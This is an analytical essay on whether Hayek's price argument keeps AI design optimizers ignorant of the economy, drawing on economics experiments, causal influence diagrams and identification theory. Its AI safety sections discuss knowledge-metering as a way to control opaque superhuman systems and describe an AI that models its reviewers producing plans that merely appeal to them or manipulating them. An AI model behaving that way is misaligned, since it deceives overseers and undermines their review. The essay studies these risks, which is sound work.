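# Hayek's argument about prices, and whether it keeps cost-minimizing design systems ignorant of the economy

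## Hayek's claim about prices and what a design optimizer does with them

Market prices let people adjust to a shortage without finding out what caused it. The best-known statement of this idea is *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945). Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist, wrote the essay as part of a long dispute over whether one central authority with good enough statistics could run an economy as well as markets do. He thought it could not, and his reason concerned knowledge.

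Engineers and chemists use programs that search for cheap designs and take their costs from price lists. If a person can use tin sensibly while knowing nothing about tin mines, perhaps a program can find cheap designs while knowing nothing about the economy that supplies the parts. Some AI safety researchers have proposed building very capable systems that hold little knowledge of the world, so it would be convenient if using prices kept a program ignorant without extra work. Whether it does depends a good deal on what exactly Hayek argued.

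### The essay

Hayek complained that economists of his day treated the economic problem as one of calculating the best allocation from everyone's preferences and all the available resources. That assumes away the hard part, because nobody has all the data. Different people hold different pieces of it, and many pieces are temporary facts that no general science covers, such as a half-idle machine or a tramp steamer about to sail with room in the hold. Hayek doubted that such facts could ever reach a planning board as statistics, because a statistician has to lump together items that differ in location and quality, and the decision may depend on those differences. So he wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot".

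The man on the spot knows his workshop, but almost anything that happens anywhere could bear on what he ought to do in it. Hayek argued that he needs to know very little of this. He needs to know how much harder each thing has become to get, compared with the other things he uses or makes, but not why. For example, a manufacturer need not care why buyers want more screws of one size than another this month, or why paper bags are easier to get than canvas ones.

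Hayek's example is tin. Suppose someone finds a new use for tin, or one of its sources disappears. Tin users need to know only that part of their usual supply now earns more elsewhere, so they must economize. They don't need to know which event made tin scarce, and Hayek writes that "it is very significant that it does not matter". Most of them also don't need to know where the more urgent need arose, or for whose benefit they are cutting back. A few people know of the new demand directly and move tin toward it. Others notice the gap this leaves and fill it from other sources. The effect spreads to tin's substitutes, the substitutes of those substitutes, and the things people make from tin and whatever can replace them. Tens of thousands of people end up using tin more sparingly, though perhaps only a handful know the cause.

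Hayek used the phrase "economy of knowledge" for how little each participant in a price system needs to know in order to act rightly. He compared producers to an engineer who watches "the hands of a few dials", because they follow a few prices and adjust to changes they may know about only through those prices. He claimed that they adjust in the right direction, though not perfectly, and less reliably as prices become rigid.

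Hayek's example rests on an argument from the logic of choice. Even a single mind that held all the data for a small, closed economy, he says, would not rework its whole plan at every small change. It would give each scarce resource a number that sums up how much the resource matters to everything else in the plan, and then adjust quantities against those numbers. The number can't be derived from the resource itself, so someone could know all of tin's chemistry and still have no idea what it should cost.

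### What the wording leaves open

Hayek asks how much the man on the spot needs to know, not how much he could find out from the same prices if he tried. A tin user who studied ten years of old price lists might well work out that a mine had closed. That would not make him any better at economizing tin that day, and it would not affect Hayek's argument. Hayek's own examples include people who make a living by finding things out, such as the arbitrageur, who profits from differences between local prices. His claim about ignorance covers "the great majority", not everyone.

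Hayek also assumes that each participant sees only a little. He writes that the whole acts as one market because people's "limited individual fields of vision" overlap enough for the relevant information to pass through intermediaries. This fairly describes a tin user in 1945, but it is an assumption about people, and nothing about prices guarantees it. A program that loads every price in a catalogue each night does not have a limited field of vision in Hayek's sense, though it may be limited in other ways.

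Hayek starts to say that there is one price for any commodity, then corrects himself and says that local prices are connected in a way that depends on the cost of transport and similar things. For his purposes this is a passing qualification, but it means that local prices form a pattern that depends on distances, ports and roads. Someone who compares prices across regions might therefore learn about those too.

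### Price-takers and relative prices

A price-taker is a buyer or seller too small for its own choices to move the prices it faces. OpenStax's *Perfect competition and why it matters* describes a wheat grower who looks up the going price on a computer or hears it on the radio. Supply and demand across the whole market set that price, and the grower sells nothing if he asks for a penny more.

A relative price is the ratio of one good's price to another's. If a kilogram of tin costs ten times as much as a kilogram of some other metal, tin's relative price is ten in any currency. If every price in the economy rises by 10 percent, no relative price changes, and nobody has a reason to switch materials. Hayek had relative prices in mind when he wrote that the manufacturer's question is always one of relative importance.

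### The problem a design optimizer solves

A design optimizer is a system that searches for the cheapest design meeting stated performance requirements. Write x for the list of input quantities (so much steel, so much copper, so many hours of machining), p for the list of their prices, f(x) for the performance that the inputs achieve, and y for the performance the customer demands. The optimizer's problem is then:

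minimize p·x subject to f(x) ≥ y

Here p·x is the total cost, the sum of each quantity times its price. Economists have long studied this as a firm's problem, with f(x) as the firm's output. Saporiti works through it in *Notes on Producer Theory*, as does Border (1998) in *The old-fashioned approach to comparative statics of cost minimization*. A real design usually has several requirements at once (strength, weight, heat resistance), which adds constraints but doesn't change the form of the problem.

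Two properties of the solution matter here. Multiply every price by the same number and the cheapest design stays the cheapest, so only relative prices affect the choice. And when one input gets dearer, the optimizer never uses more of it. Border derives this with calculus, assuming that f is smooth. A shorter argument does without smoothness, which helps, since real designers often pick whole parts from a catalogue. Let x be the cheapest design at the old prices p, and x′ the cheapest at the new prices p′. Then p·x ≤ p·x′, because x was cheapest at p, and p′·x′ ≤ p′·x, because x′ is cheapest at p′. Add the two inequalities and rearrange:

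(p′ − p)·(x′ − x) ≤ 0

If only the price of tin rose, every term except tin's drops out, and what remains implies that the use of tin did not rise.

If f is smooth, there is also a rule for how far to substitute one input for another. At the optimum, the ratio of any two inputs' marginal contributions to performance equals the ratio of their prices, so the last dollar spent on each input buys the same improvement. For example, a hypothetical product might need tin and a second metal, with performance equal to the square root of the two quantities multiplied together. The cheapest design uses y·√(p₂/p₁) of tin, where y is the required performance, p₁ is the price of tin and p₂ is the price of the other metal. If tin becomes four times as expensive, the optimizer halves the tin and doubles the other metal.

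This is Hayek's tin user written as an equation. A lost mine and a new use for tin would enter the calculation through the same number, p₁, and if they raise p₁ equally, they lead to the same design. But the equation specifies only what the right answer depends on, not what else the system computing it might hold in memory or have picked up while learning to compute it.

### Tools that already work from prices

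Existing tools do versions of this. A price feed is the price data a design optimizer gets, in training or in use. Feeds vary a lot in how much data they contain.

*Scalable and Cost-Efficient de Novo Template-Based Molecular Generation* (Gaiński, Boussif and colleagues, 2025) presents SCENT, an AI system that proposes candidate drug molecules by assembling purchasable building blocks through known reactions. It estimates the cost of each step by adding the price of the new building blocks to the cost so far, then dividing by the reaction's yield. If an intermediate costs $10, the next block costs $5 and half the material survives the reaction, the product costs $30. The system learns to favor cheaper routes. In a test with a small library of building blocks, this guidance cut the average cost of high-scoring molecules by about a third, from 37.1 to 23.7 on the researchers' scale. SCENT is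 not a pure cost minimizer, since it is also designed to find good and varied molecules, but its only cost information about each building block is a price, with no explanation of how that price arose.

Chemists at dozens of companies have used ASKCOS, a planning tool that works backward from a target molecule until it reaches ingredients someone sells. According to *ASKCOS* (Tu, Choure and colleagues, 2025), the tool displays a price for each molecule and can rank finished routes by the cost of their starting materials. Its default list of purchasable chemicals has a few hundred thousand entries from five suppliers. Price hardly affects the search itself, which scores an ingredient 1 if someone sells it and 0 if not.

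Energy engineers go furthest in adopting economists' vocabulary. The IDAES software for designing energy systems includes a component named PriceTakerModel, which, according to IDAES's *Price Taker*, assumes a plant too small to affect the market significantly. The user supplies a series of electricity prices, and the software optimizes the plant's design and operation against them. Unlike a cost minimizer, it maximizes profit and uses the prices to calculate revenue, but it also takes them as given. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Price-Taker*, call this approach the de facto standard for sizing such systems. They modelled adding a battery to an 847-megawatt wind farm on a test grid loosely resembling the American Southwest, once with fixed prices and once with a simulated market that responded to the battery. The fixed-price version overstated electricity revenue by up to 178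 percent and the project's net present value by up to 50 percent, because a battery of that size changes the prices it is meant to profit from.

So price-taking assumes that a buyer is too small to move prices, and that assumption can fail for a design optimizer too. One product rarely moves the price of copper. But if thousands of manufacturers consulted the same optimizer, they might all abandon copper in the same week, and the optimizer would then be working from prices that its own advice had moved. The wind farm case also differs from Hayek's image of watching a few dials, because its price-taker model uses a full year of hourly prices at one point on the grid.

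### Why anyone would want the ignorance

Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, offers the most developed reason. He wanted a way to use opaque AI systems with superhuman problem-solving ability before anyone had fully solved the problem of controlling them. His proposal separates the ability to learn from the knowledge a system has learned. A capable AI builds the smallest program that can still learn whatever people teach it (MDL stands for minimum description length, a measure of how compactly something can be specified). This program leaves out most facts, because they take up space and are easy to teach again later. People then teach copies of the nearly empty learner a narrow, audited curriculum, a step Drexler calls knowledge metering. They can restart each copy from a saved state so that it retains nothing between tasks.

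The safety argument is that a specific plan for acting on the outside world has to contain many specific facts about it, so a system without those facts would have trouble forming one. Engineering is Drexler's main example. One component talks with the user and turns the request into an essentially physical specification, which other components use to generate and test designs. He imagines systems that specialize in hypersonic aircraft and have no knowledge of politics or human language.

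Drexler himself raises the main objection, which is that controlling what goes into a system does not settle what the system can infer from it. He thinks the limits on inference are clear in some areas. For example, nobody can guess a language's vocabulary from unrelated sources. For samples of informal knowledge about the world, he concedes, the extent of possible inference may be "extraordinarily hard to judge". He also warns that people could combine safe specialists into an unsafe whole, and FHI, the Oxford institute that published the report, described the range of safe applications as an open question. Drexler's engineering sketch contains no price list, so he never had to decide whether the limits on inference from prices are clear or hard to judge. Prices resemble vocabulary in that last Tuesday's price of tin cannot be derived from physics. Someone has to give the system that price,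 which also gives it whatever can be inferred from the price.

In a related proposal, the 2019 post *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant urged more work on safe AI systems that do not model humans. Suppose an AI designs a city's transit system and its reviewers like the plans. If the AI knows nothing about human judgment, their approval is decent evidence that the plans are good. If it has a detailed model of the reviewers, their approval is weaker evidence, because the AI may have found a plan that merely appeals to them. Kumar and Garrabrant add that a system with an accurate model of people is already close to one that can manipulate them, which makes ordinary bugs more dangerous.

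Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, raised the main objection in a conversation with Garrabrant, published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021). People make AI systems safer partly by overseeing how they reason, and a system that has to satisfy human overseers will probably learn about humans. Preventing a system from modeling humans may therefore mean giving up that oversight. Shah did favor steering AI toward physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, which makes design work one of the more promising areas in which to try doing without human models. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that even a task that seems independent of people reveals a little about the human motives behind it. Prices are a difficult case because they depend partly on what people want.

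### The question

A design optimizer needs prices, and by Hayek's reasoning it can respond to them correctly without knowing their causes. Does receiving only prices keep it from learning about the economy behind them, or could it infer much of that economy from a price panel, which records the prices of many goods over time and across regions or suppliers? For example, it might infer which regions trade with each other or when a source of supply failed.

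Hayek was explaining how people who know very little manage to coordinate. He made no claim about machines, or about what could be learned by studying many prices over time. The ignorance argument is the step from "a price-taker need not know the causes of prices" to "a price-taking optimizer will not know them", and anyone who relies on that step has to justify it.

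## The case that prices keep an optimizer ignorant

The ignorance argument has more steps than its one-line version suggests, and Hayek supplied only some of them. In full, it runs:

1. The current price of an input carries everything about the outside economy that matters to a price-taker's costs.
2. So an optimizer that has the price gains nothing by also knowing what caused it.
3. A system does not acquire knowledge that gains it nothing, and in any case the price feed contains prices, not causes.
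4. So an optimizer that receives only prices stays ignorant of the economy behind them.

Hayek argued for the first premise, and for the second as a claim about what people need to know. He wrote that the causes of a change in scarcity are "of no interest" to the man on the spot beyond their effect on his surroundings. The third premise and the conclusion are additions to his argument. He came closest to them when he remarked that people guided by prices "usually do not know why they are made to do what they do", though he was describing busy people in 1945.

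Truth on the Market's *How Much Information Do Markets Require?* (2023) recounts how a series of papers in the 1970s and 1980s made the claim about need precise by working out how little information a competitive market requires of its participants. One measure was how many numbers people have to exchange. With 100 traders and two goods, a market needs only one relative price and the amounts that 99 of the traders buy or sell, since the last trader's amount follows from the rest. Under standard assumptions, no other arrangement that always reaches an efficient outcome can use fewer numbers. The result covers only what people must send each other, so it doesn't limit what someone could work out from the messages.

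### Copper or aluminium

Suppose an optimizer has to choose between copper and aluminium for a length of power cable. Either metal can carry the required current with the specified loss.

The resistance of a wire is ρL/A, where ρ is the metal's resistivity, L is the wire's length and A is its cross-sectional area. For two wires of the same length to have the same resistance, A must be proportional to ρ. A wire's mass is its density times L times A, so the mass of metal needed is proportional to resistivity times density. With resistivity in hundred-millionths of an ohm-metre and density in grams per cubic centimetre, that product is 1.68 × 8.96, or about 15.1, for pure copper and 2.65 × 2.70, or about 7.2, for pure aluminium. The ratio is 2.1, so 1 kg of aluminium conducts as well as 2.1 kg of copper over the same length, though the aluminium wire is thicker.

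Suppose this cable needs exactly those amounts, and that the aluminium version needs $15 of extra fittings because aluminium is bulkier and its surface oxidizes. The prices are illustrative. With aluminium at $3 per kilogram, the aluminium cable costs 3 + 15 = $18. The copper cable costs 2.1 times the price of copper per kilogram. The optimizer therefore switches to aluminium when copper rises above $8.57 per kilogram (18/2.1).

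If copper costs $8, the copper cable costs $16.80 and the optimizer chooses it. If copper then rises to $9, the copper cable costs $18.90, and the optimizer saves 90 cents by switching. The price may have risen because miners went on strike, car makers started buying more copper, or a government imposed a tariff. An optimizer with a full report on the strike would compare the same two costs and save the same 90 cents.

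The value of information is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do by learning a fact before deciding. Suppose the optimizer has to choose before it has the price, and copper is equally likely to cost $7 or $9. Copper then has the lower expected cost, at $16.80. If the optimizer had the price first, it would choose a $14.70 copper cable half the time and an $18 aluminium one the other half, for an average of $16.35. Having the price first is therefore worth 45 cents per cable. If the optimizer already has the $9 price, learning whether a strike or a tariff caused it is worth nothing.

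News of a strike is useful, though, when an optimizer doesn't have the price. If copper costs $9 during a strike and $7 otherwise, the optimizer would gain the same 45 cents from the news. Information about the cause substitutes for the price, so it stops being useful once the price is available.

### The argument as a diagram

The cable example uses particular numbers. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues developed a method that can reach the same kind of conclusion for any numbers, using only a graph of what affects what. They designed it to predict which facts an AI system trained toward some objective would have reason to use.

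The graph is a causal influence diagram, which is a set of variables joined by arrows, with no loops. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. Some variables are decisions, some are utilities (what the decision-maker is trying to maximize), and the rest are facts about the world. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the decision-maker sees the variable before choosing.

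The cable example needs four variables. S is the cause of the price change, P is the price of copper, D is the design and U is the utility, which here is the cost with a minus sign in front. The arrows are:

S → P, P → D, P → U, D → U

The diagram has no arrow from D to P, because a price-taker's choice does not move the price. It also has no arrow from S to U, because a strike affects the cable's cost only through the price of copper. Omitting that arrow expresses Hayek's premise that the price carries everything relevant.

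The cause has value of information if the optimizer can expect to do better once an arrow from S to D lets it see the cause as well. Everitt and colleagues proved that this is possible for some choice of numbers if and only if at least one path between S and U remains open when P and D are known. A known variable closes any path that passes through it, except where two arrows on the path meet head to head. A path through such a variable is closed unless the decision-maker knows that variable or something it affects.

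The enlarged graph has four paths from S to U:

- S → P → U, which P closes.
- S → D → U, which D closes.
- S → P → D → U, which P and D both close.
- S → D ← P → U, where two arrows meet at D. Knowing D opens the path there, but P still closes it.

Once the optimizer knows the price, learning the price's cause tells it nothing more about its costs, so the cause has no value of information in any model that fits this graph, whatever the prices and probabilities. Earlier researchers had shown that closed paths imply no value of information. Everitt and colleagues gave the first correct proof of the converse, so nobody can make the test more precise without knowing more than the graph.

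A second test is whether the decision changes when the cause does. Everitt and colleagues say there is a response incentive on a variable when every optimal policy would sometimes decide differently if that variable were different. Such an incentive is possible if and only if a chain of arrows still runs from the variable to the decision once we remove any arrows into the decision from observations that fail the first test. Here the chain S → P → D remains because the price has value. Whether the incentive actually exists depends on the numbers. A strike that raises copper from $7 to $8 does not change the cable's metal, but one that raises it from $8 to $9 does.

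Together, the two results restate Hayek's point about tin. The best design changes when a tin mine closes, but the designer gains nothing by learning about the mine.

Everitt and colleagues' example has the same structure. A hypothetical university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attended, and the school affects the student's education and grades. Once the predictor knows the school, knowing race as well wouldn't improve its predictions, yet the best predictions still respond to race through the school. The university can stop this by withholding the school from the predictor, but then knowing race would help, and the predictor would use it if it ever got access. Hiding prices to keep an optimizer ignorant has a similar drawback, because an optimizer that can't see the price of copper has a use for news about strikes.

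Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this analysis depends on having drawn the right graph, that a graph can't measure how strong an incentive is, and that graphs are poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time. The cable diagram assumes that there is no delay between design and purchase, and that a shortage shows up in the price. The second assumption can fail when quoted prices are rigid. Hayek wrote that changes in scarcity then work to a considerable extent through the other terms of a contract. For example, a supplier might keep copper at $8 during a strike but deliver it three months late. If late delivery is costly, the strike affects the optimizer's costs without changing the price. An optimizer with only the quoted price would gain from knowing about the strike or, more simply, from having delivery times in its feed.

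### Markets of people who know only their own values

The cable optimizer receives a price that already reflects the scarcity of copper. Hayek also thought that people who each know very little could produce such prices, and economists have tested this in laboratories.

Smith (1962) divided volunteers at random into buyers and sellers of a fictitious good. Each buyer got a card with the most he was willing to pay for one unit, which no other buyer or seller knew. Sellers likewise had private costs. They traded in a double auction, where any buyer can announce a bid and any seller an asking price at any time, and everyone learns of the bids, asking prices and trades. Because Smith had chosen the numbers, he could calculate the price at which supply equals demand and the largest total gain the group could make. Economists score these markets by efficiency, the share of that largest gain that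 the traders achieve.

Prices quickly approached the calculated level, and the gains came close to the maximum. Gjerstad and Shachat point out in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that an earlier experiment by Edward Chamberlin had gone much worse. His buyers and sellers met at random and bargained in pairs, prices swung widely, and the group captured only a fraction of the available gains. So private information was no obstacle in itself, but it mattered a lot whether everyone could see the bids and prices.

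In 1982 Smith tied these results to Hayek in *Markets as Economizers of Information* (reprinted as Smith, 1991) and named the idea the Hayek hypothesis. *Testing the Hayek hypothesis*, by Al-Ubaydli, Boettke and Albrecht, describes it as the claim that traders can realize the gains from trade when information is scattered among them, even if they are not price-takers and nobody directs the market. Smith compared it with two alternatives. One was that markets are efficient when there are enough traders to make each one a price-taker. The other was that traders need complete knowledge of supply and demand in advance.

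Smith tested the hypothesis by reviewing laboratory markets, and Al-Ubaydli and colleagues report that he found strong support for it. *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* (Kimbrough and Smyth, 2018) lists the design of one session that Smith published in the same year as his review. Four buyers and four sellers, each with private values or costs, traded by computer for ten periods. In the first five periods, sellers had five more units to sell than buyers wanted, and in the last five, buyers wanted five more than sellers had. Eight traders are far too few to be price-takers in the textbook sense.

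Smith and Arlington Williams later ran six sessions on this pattern, which Kimbrough and Smyth use as their baseline. The test is demanding because at the equilibrium price one side of the market makes the whole gain of $1.10 per unit and the other side earns only a ten-cent commission. Prices still reached the equilibrium within five periods in every session, and traders completed every worthwhile trade in 28 of 30 periods. Then the experimenters changed how many units each person could trade, which moved the equilibrium so that the other side got the whole gain. Prices quickly moved to the new equilibrium. Much as in Hayek's tin example, supply and demand shifted, nobody saw the whole change, and the market adjusted anyway.

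In four early sessions, Smith told all the traders every value and cost, and prices no longer converged reliably. His explanation was that sellers who saw how unequal the gains were held out for a higher price, and buyers agreed to pay it. But full information does not always keep prices from converging. Kimbrough and Smyth ran new sessions with full information and found that average prices ended within six cents of the equilibrium. When they adjusted the numbers to create market power, so that a single buyer could lower the price by holding back, final prices averaged 90 cents below equilibrium. Prices also missed the equilibrium in sessions with market power where traders knew only their own values or costs. Market power therefore mattered more than how much the traders knew about each other.

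The economist John List took the same kind of experiment to sports-memorabilia conventions, with dealers as sellers and ordinary visitors as buyers. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues report that each market had 24 traders, who knew only their own value or cost and bargained face to face at the dealers' tables. Efficiency averaged 90 percent over all 90 rounds, and 95 percent in the third to fifth rounds of each session. Children under 13 averaged 69 percent, rising to 87 percent in their last two rounds. When List varied the traders' experience, efficiency was lowest, at 82 percent, when both sides were experienced, although he ran only one session of each kind.

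Beckmann and Werding (1994), in *Markets and the Use of Knowledge*, caution that Hayek claimed more than Smith tested. They divide his view into three propositions: that competitive markets exhaust the gains from trade, that they lead people to decide as if everyone had all of society's information, and that they reward people for discovering new facts. Smith's 1982 test covers only the first. The third is hard to reconcile with any general claim that causes are worthless to know, because nobody would profit from finding anything out if prices already reflected everything. So the ignorance argument can apply at most to buyers like Hayek's tin users.

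### Traders with no intelligence at all

In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder went further and replaced the people with programs that made random offers, which they called zero-intelligence traders. In one version, a buyer bid a random amount between zero and its value for the good, and a seller asked a random amount between its cost and some ceiling. The other version had no such limits. In a double auction, the traders with limits came close to 100 percent efficiency, and those without them did not. Gode and Sunder concluded that the rules of the market produce most of this efficiency, and that "learning, intelligence, or profit motivation is not necessary".

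Economists often cite this result, but Gjerstad and Shachat argue that it is mostly a mistake. They first object that prices in these simulations do not converge. The median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for the random traders and 1.70 for people. To illustrate the lack of convergence, Gjerstad and Shachat describe a grain exchange where the first three wheat contracts of the day sell for $624, $371 and $736, and prices vary like this every day.

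They also object to what Gode and Sunder called a budget constraint, a market rule that stops buyers from bidding more than their value. A real market has no such rule, because its organizers don't know what a good is worth to each buyer and don't care if someone brings extra money. The rule makes each program refuse trades that would lose it money, which is a minimal form of rational behavior. Since only the programs with this limit reached efficient outcomes, the traders' behavior must have contributed to the efficiency.

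Gjerstad and Shachat seem right about both points, but their criticism does little to weaken the ignorance argument. Trading programs that have only their own values to go on and refuse losing deals still get a market most of the way to efficiency, without any information about supply or demand. Stable prices are harder to get that way. Gjerstad and Shachat got them from a different set of programs, which used past bids, asking prices and trades to estimate how likely an offer was to succeed, and then made the offer with the highest expected profit. With these programs the standard deviation was 1.74, about the same as for people. The programs had no information about why supply or demand was at a given level, but they did have to analyze the market's record, which is more than watching a few dials.

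These experiments are good evidence that traders can do well while knowing little, but weaker evidence about what traders end up knowing, because an efficiency score is the same whether or not a buyer has worked out the sellers' costs by the fifth round.

### Hiding information inside programs

Programmers also organize their work so that each of them needs to know less. In 1972 the computer scientist David Parnas argued for dividing a program into modules that each hide a design decision likely to change. Modules depend only on each other's fixed interfaces, so a programmer can rewrite the inside of one without changing the rest. Software engineers call this information hiding.

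Mark Miller and Eric Drexler (the Drexler of the knowledge-metering proposal) connected it with Hayek in their 1988 essay *Markets and Computation*. They proposed software whose parts buy and sell processor time, memory and services from each other. For example, a component could decide whether to store a result or recompute it later by comparing the prices of memory and processing. Neither the component nor its programmer would need information about which other programs had made memory scarce. The programmer's not needing it matters in a system too large for anyone to understand as a whole.

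This helps the ignorance argument because it describes software that can allocate resources sensibly while each part has only prices and its own task to work with. But the comparison has a limit, because an interface still lets some information out even when a well-designed programming language stops one module from reading another's private data. Attackers have recovered secret encryption keys just by timing a program's replies. Similarly, a price removes the need to know what is behind it, but doesn't necessarily stop anyone from inferring it.

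### From not needing to not knowing

An optimizer could know what causes prices even if it had no use for that knowledge. To rule this out, the ignorance argument relies on two claims, one about what systems acquire and another about what prices contain.

Training adjusts a system in whatever direction improves its score. If the score is the cost of the finished design, two versions that choose the same cable at every price score the same, even if one also contains a model of the copper industry. Training therefore doesn't reward the extra model, and if the system's capacity is scarce or the developers penalize size, training should favor the version without it. Drexler's distillation proposal relies on this kind of pressure.

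Everitt and colleagues' proof lends this some support, because it shows that there is always an optimal policy that ignores every observation without value. An optimizer could therefore see a daily report on the world's copper mines, disregard it and still produce the cheapest cables. But the proof does not show that every optimal policy ignores such observations, so it does not show that an optimizer must stay ignorant of the causes of prices. If two cables cost exactly the same and nothing penalizes the use of extra information, an optimizer could choose between them according to the mining news and still minimize cost.

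The claim about what prices contain doesn't depend on training at all. Summing up many facts in one price loses most of them, because many different situations lead to the same number. Suppose an optimizer thinks a strike is twice as likely as a tariff, and then sees copper at $9. By Bayes' rule:

odds after seeing the price = odds before × (probability of $9 given a strike ÷ probability of $9 given a tariff)

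If a strike and a tariff are equally likely to lead to a price of $9, the fraction is 1 and the odds remain two to one. The optimizer has learned that copper is scarce, but nothing about which of the two caused the scarcity. Greater intelligence would not help, because the rule already describes the best possible inference. An optimizer that had never learned what strikes and tariffs are would have no odds to start with, and it could not learn what they are from a price alone.

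This argument is strong for an optimizer that receives one price of copper at one moment. It assumes that the competing causes are about equally likely to produce that price, and many events could plausibly bring copper to $9. The assumption is harder to make when the optimizer also receives yesterday's price, the price in another country and the price of aluminium.

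## The case that many prices together reveal the economy behind them

Hayek's tin user sees today's price of tin in his own town, but a design optimizer may have the price of tin in every town on every day for years. Two causes that lead to the same price in one place often lead to different prices in another, so an optimizer with prices from both places can tell the causes apart.

### Three towns

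Suppose three towns, A, B and C, lie along a road in that order, and the only tin mine is in A. The mine sells tin at $20 per kilogram as long as it can meet demand. A good's trade cost is the total cost of moving it between two places, including transport, tariffs and delay. For a kilogram of tin, the trade cost is $2 between A and B and $3 between B and C, in either direction.

Tin therefore costs $20 in A, $22 in B and $25 in C. If it cost $24 in B, traders could buy it in A, pay $2 to move it and make $2 on every kilogram. They would keep doing this until the gap shrank to $2. As long as tin moves from one town to the next, the gap between their prices equals the trade cost.

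Now suppose the price in B rises to $28. This could happen in at least three ways:

- Demand surges. Buyers want more tin than the mine can produce, so its price in A rises to $26, and the other towns pay that plus the trade cost.
- The mine in A closes, and a new mine in C supplies all three towns at $25. Tin now travels the other way along the road.
- A bridge between A and B collapses, and the detour adds $6 to the trade cost. The mine still sells at $20.

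| | Price in A | Price in B | Price in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 22 | 25 |
| Demand surges | 26 | 28 | 31 |
| A's mine closes and C supplies everyone | 30 | 28 | 25 |
| The route from A to B becomes dearer by 6 | 20 | 28 | 31 |

A buyer in B sees the price of tin rise from $22 to $28 whichever of the three causes is responsible, so the rise doesn't change his odds on them. With all three prices, he could be almost certain of the cause. If tin now gets cheaper toward C, the source has moved. If A's price hasn't changed, the problem is between A and B. Real prices are noisier, so they would still shift the odds, but by less.

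An optimizer can detect a broken link between two places from prices alone, without a map or any notion of a bridge. Suppose its feed has three unlabelled columns of numbers. For years the second column exceeds the first by 2 and the third exceeds the second by 3, whatever the general level of prices. Then one day the first gap jumps to 8 while the second stays at 3. A system that models these columns well represents a link between two places and the day it broke, though naming the places is a separate problem. Researchers have drawn conclusions of this kind from real prices of salt and electricity.

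The method has gaps even in this simple example. When no tin moves between two towns, the difference in their prices shows only that the trade cost is at least that large. A $6 tariff at B's border would produce the same prices as the broken bridge. A panel tends to be better for locating an event than for identifying its kind.

The clearest example of this uses the two causes Hayek named, a new use for tin and the loss of a source. Suppose the mine in A floods and loses part of its output, but no other mine opens. Tin becomes scarce in A, and the three towns pay $26, $28 and $31, just as they do when demand surges. Prices from more towns on the same road would not help tell the two causes apart, because every price would rise by $6 in both cases.

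The quantity of tin bought would show why its price rose. If the towns bought more, demand had grown, and if they bought less, supply had shrunk. The prices of other goods might also show the cause. For example, food cans are made of thin steel sheet coated with tin. If people want more canned food, canners buy more of both metals and both prices rise. If the mine floods, cans become more expensive, canners make fewer of them, and the price of steel sheet falls. An optimizer with both prices could therefore distinguish Hayek's two causes if it somehow learned how each one affects steel.

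### What no amount of data can settle

Identification is the question of whether a given kind of data, in any amount, could single out one underlying structure. The three towns' tin prices would not identify whether demand grew or supply shrank even if the records covered a thousand years.

Economists ran into this problem when they first tried to draw demand curves from market records. Stock and Trebbi (2003), in *Who Invented Instrumental Variable Regression?*, recount that in 1914 Henry Moore announced a "new type" of demand curve for pig iron. It sloped upward, as if higher prices led people to buy more. Philip Wright pointed out in a review that Moore might have drawn the supply curve by mistake. If only demand shifts, the recorded points fall along the supply curve, and if only supply shifts, they fall along the demand curve. Working (1927), in *What Do Statistical "Demand Curves" Show?*,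 argued that a fitted curve resembles whichever of the two shifted less. If both shift, the points may form a cloud that follows neither.

Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, showed why more data would not help. Take a market with these two relationships, where q is the quantity sold, p is the price, and u and v are shifts that nobody observes directly (the numbers are illustrative):

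demand: q = 100 − 2p + u

supply: q = 10 + p + v

Koopmans imagined a prankster who knows the true equations, multiplies the first by 2/3 and the second by 1/3, and adds them. Here that gives:

q = 70 − p + (2u + v)/3

The prankster presents this as the demand equation. It slopes downward, as a demand curve should, and every price and quantity the market ever produces satisfies it. But it implies that a $1 rise in price cuts purchases by one unit, when the true figure is two. No number of observations would expose the fraud, though Koopmans noted that one could detect it by knowing more about the shifts, such as that shifts in demand are independent of shifts in supply.

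The usual remedy is to find something that moves one curve and not the other. In Koopmans's example, rainfall affects the harvest but not how much people want to eat, so when rain changes the price, buyers' responses trace the demand curve. Wright had published this solution in 1928, in an appendix to a book about tariffs on animal and vegetable oils. For supply, he wrote O = eP + S, where O and P are the percentage deviations of output and price from their averages, e is the responsiveness of supply to price, and S is the shift in supply conditions. He then took a factor A that affects demand but has nothing to do with supply conditions, multiplied the equation by A and summed over all the observations. The term with S drops out because A and S are unrelated, which leaves:

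e = ΣAO / ΣAP

Stock and Trebbi infer that Wright's A was the price of a substitute. If so, one of the earliest outside factors in economics was a price, and a price panel may contain many candidates for the same role. But these prices are rarely as good as rainfall. If butter becomes scarce, some buyers turn to its substitutes and push their prices up, so a substitute's price is not independent of butter's supply. Wright's formula also requires output data, which a feed of prices doesn't include.

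Koopmans drew the general lesson that, without a theory of how the market works, statistical analysis can reveal regularities but not the behavior that produced them. This favors the ignorance argument, because an optimizer with no economic theory might learn that prices in two towns move together without learning why.

But data can identify some facts about an economy without identifying others. In another of Koopmans's examples, demand depends on this year's income and last year's. The data cannot identify how buyers respond to price, but they do identify how much last year's income matters relative to this year's. Similarly, prices in the three towns identify which way tin travels and what it costs to move it, but not whether demand grew or supply shrank. So the prankster's trick shows only that some data cannot identify some facts about an economy. Anyone relying on an optimizer's ignorance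 would have to check that its data cannot identify the facts they care about.

### From prices to what people want

The most ambitious claim about the information in prices is that it includes the preferences of everyone in the economy. For a while economists thought that market data could reveal almost nothing about those preferences. In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that, with enough people in an economy, their combined demand can respond to prices in almost any way, even if each person chooses consistently. Kenneth Arrow concluded that if people differ in ways nobody can specify, "very few, if any, inferences can be made".

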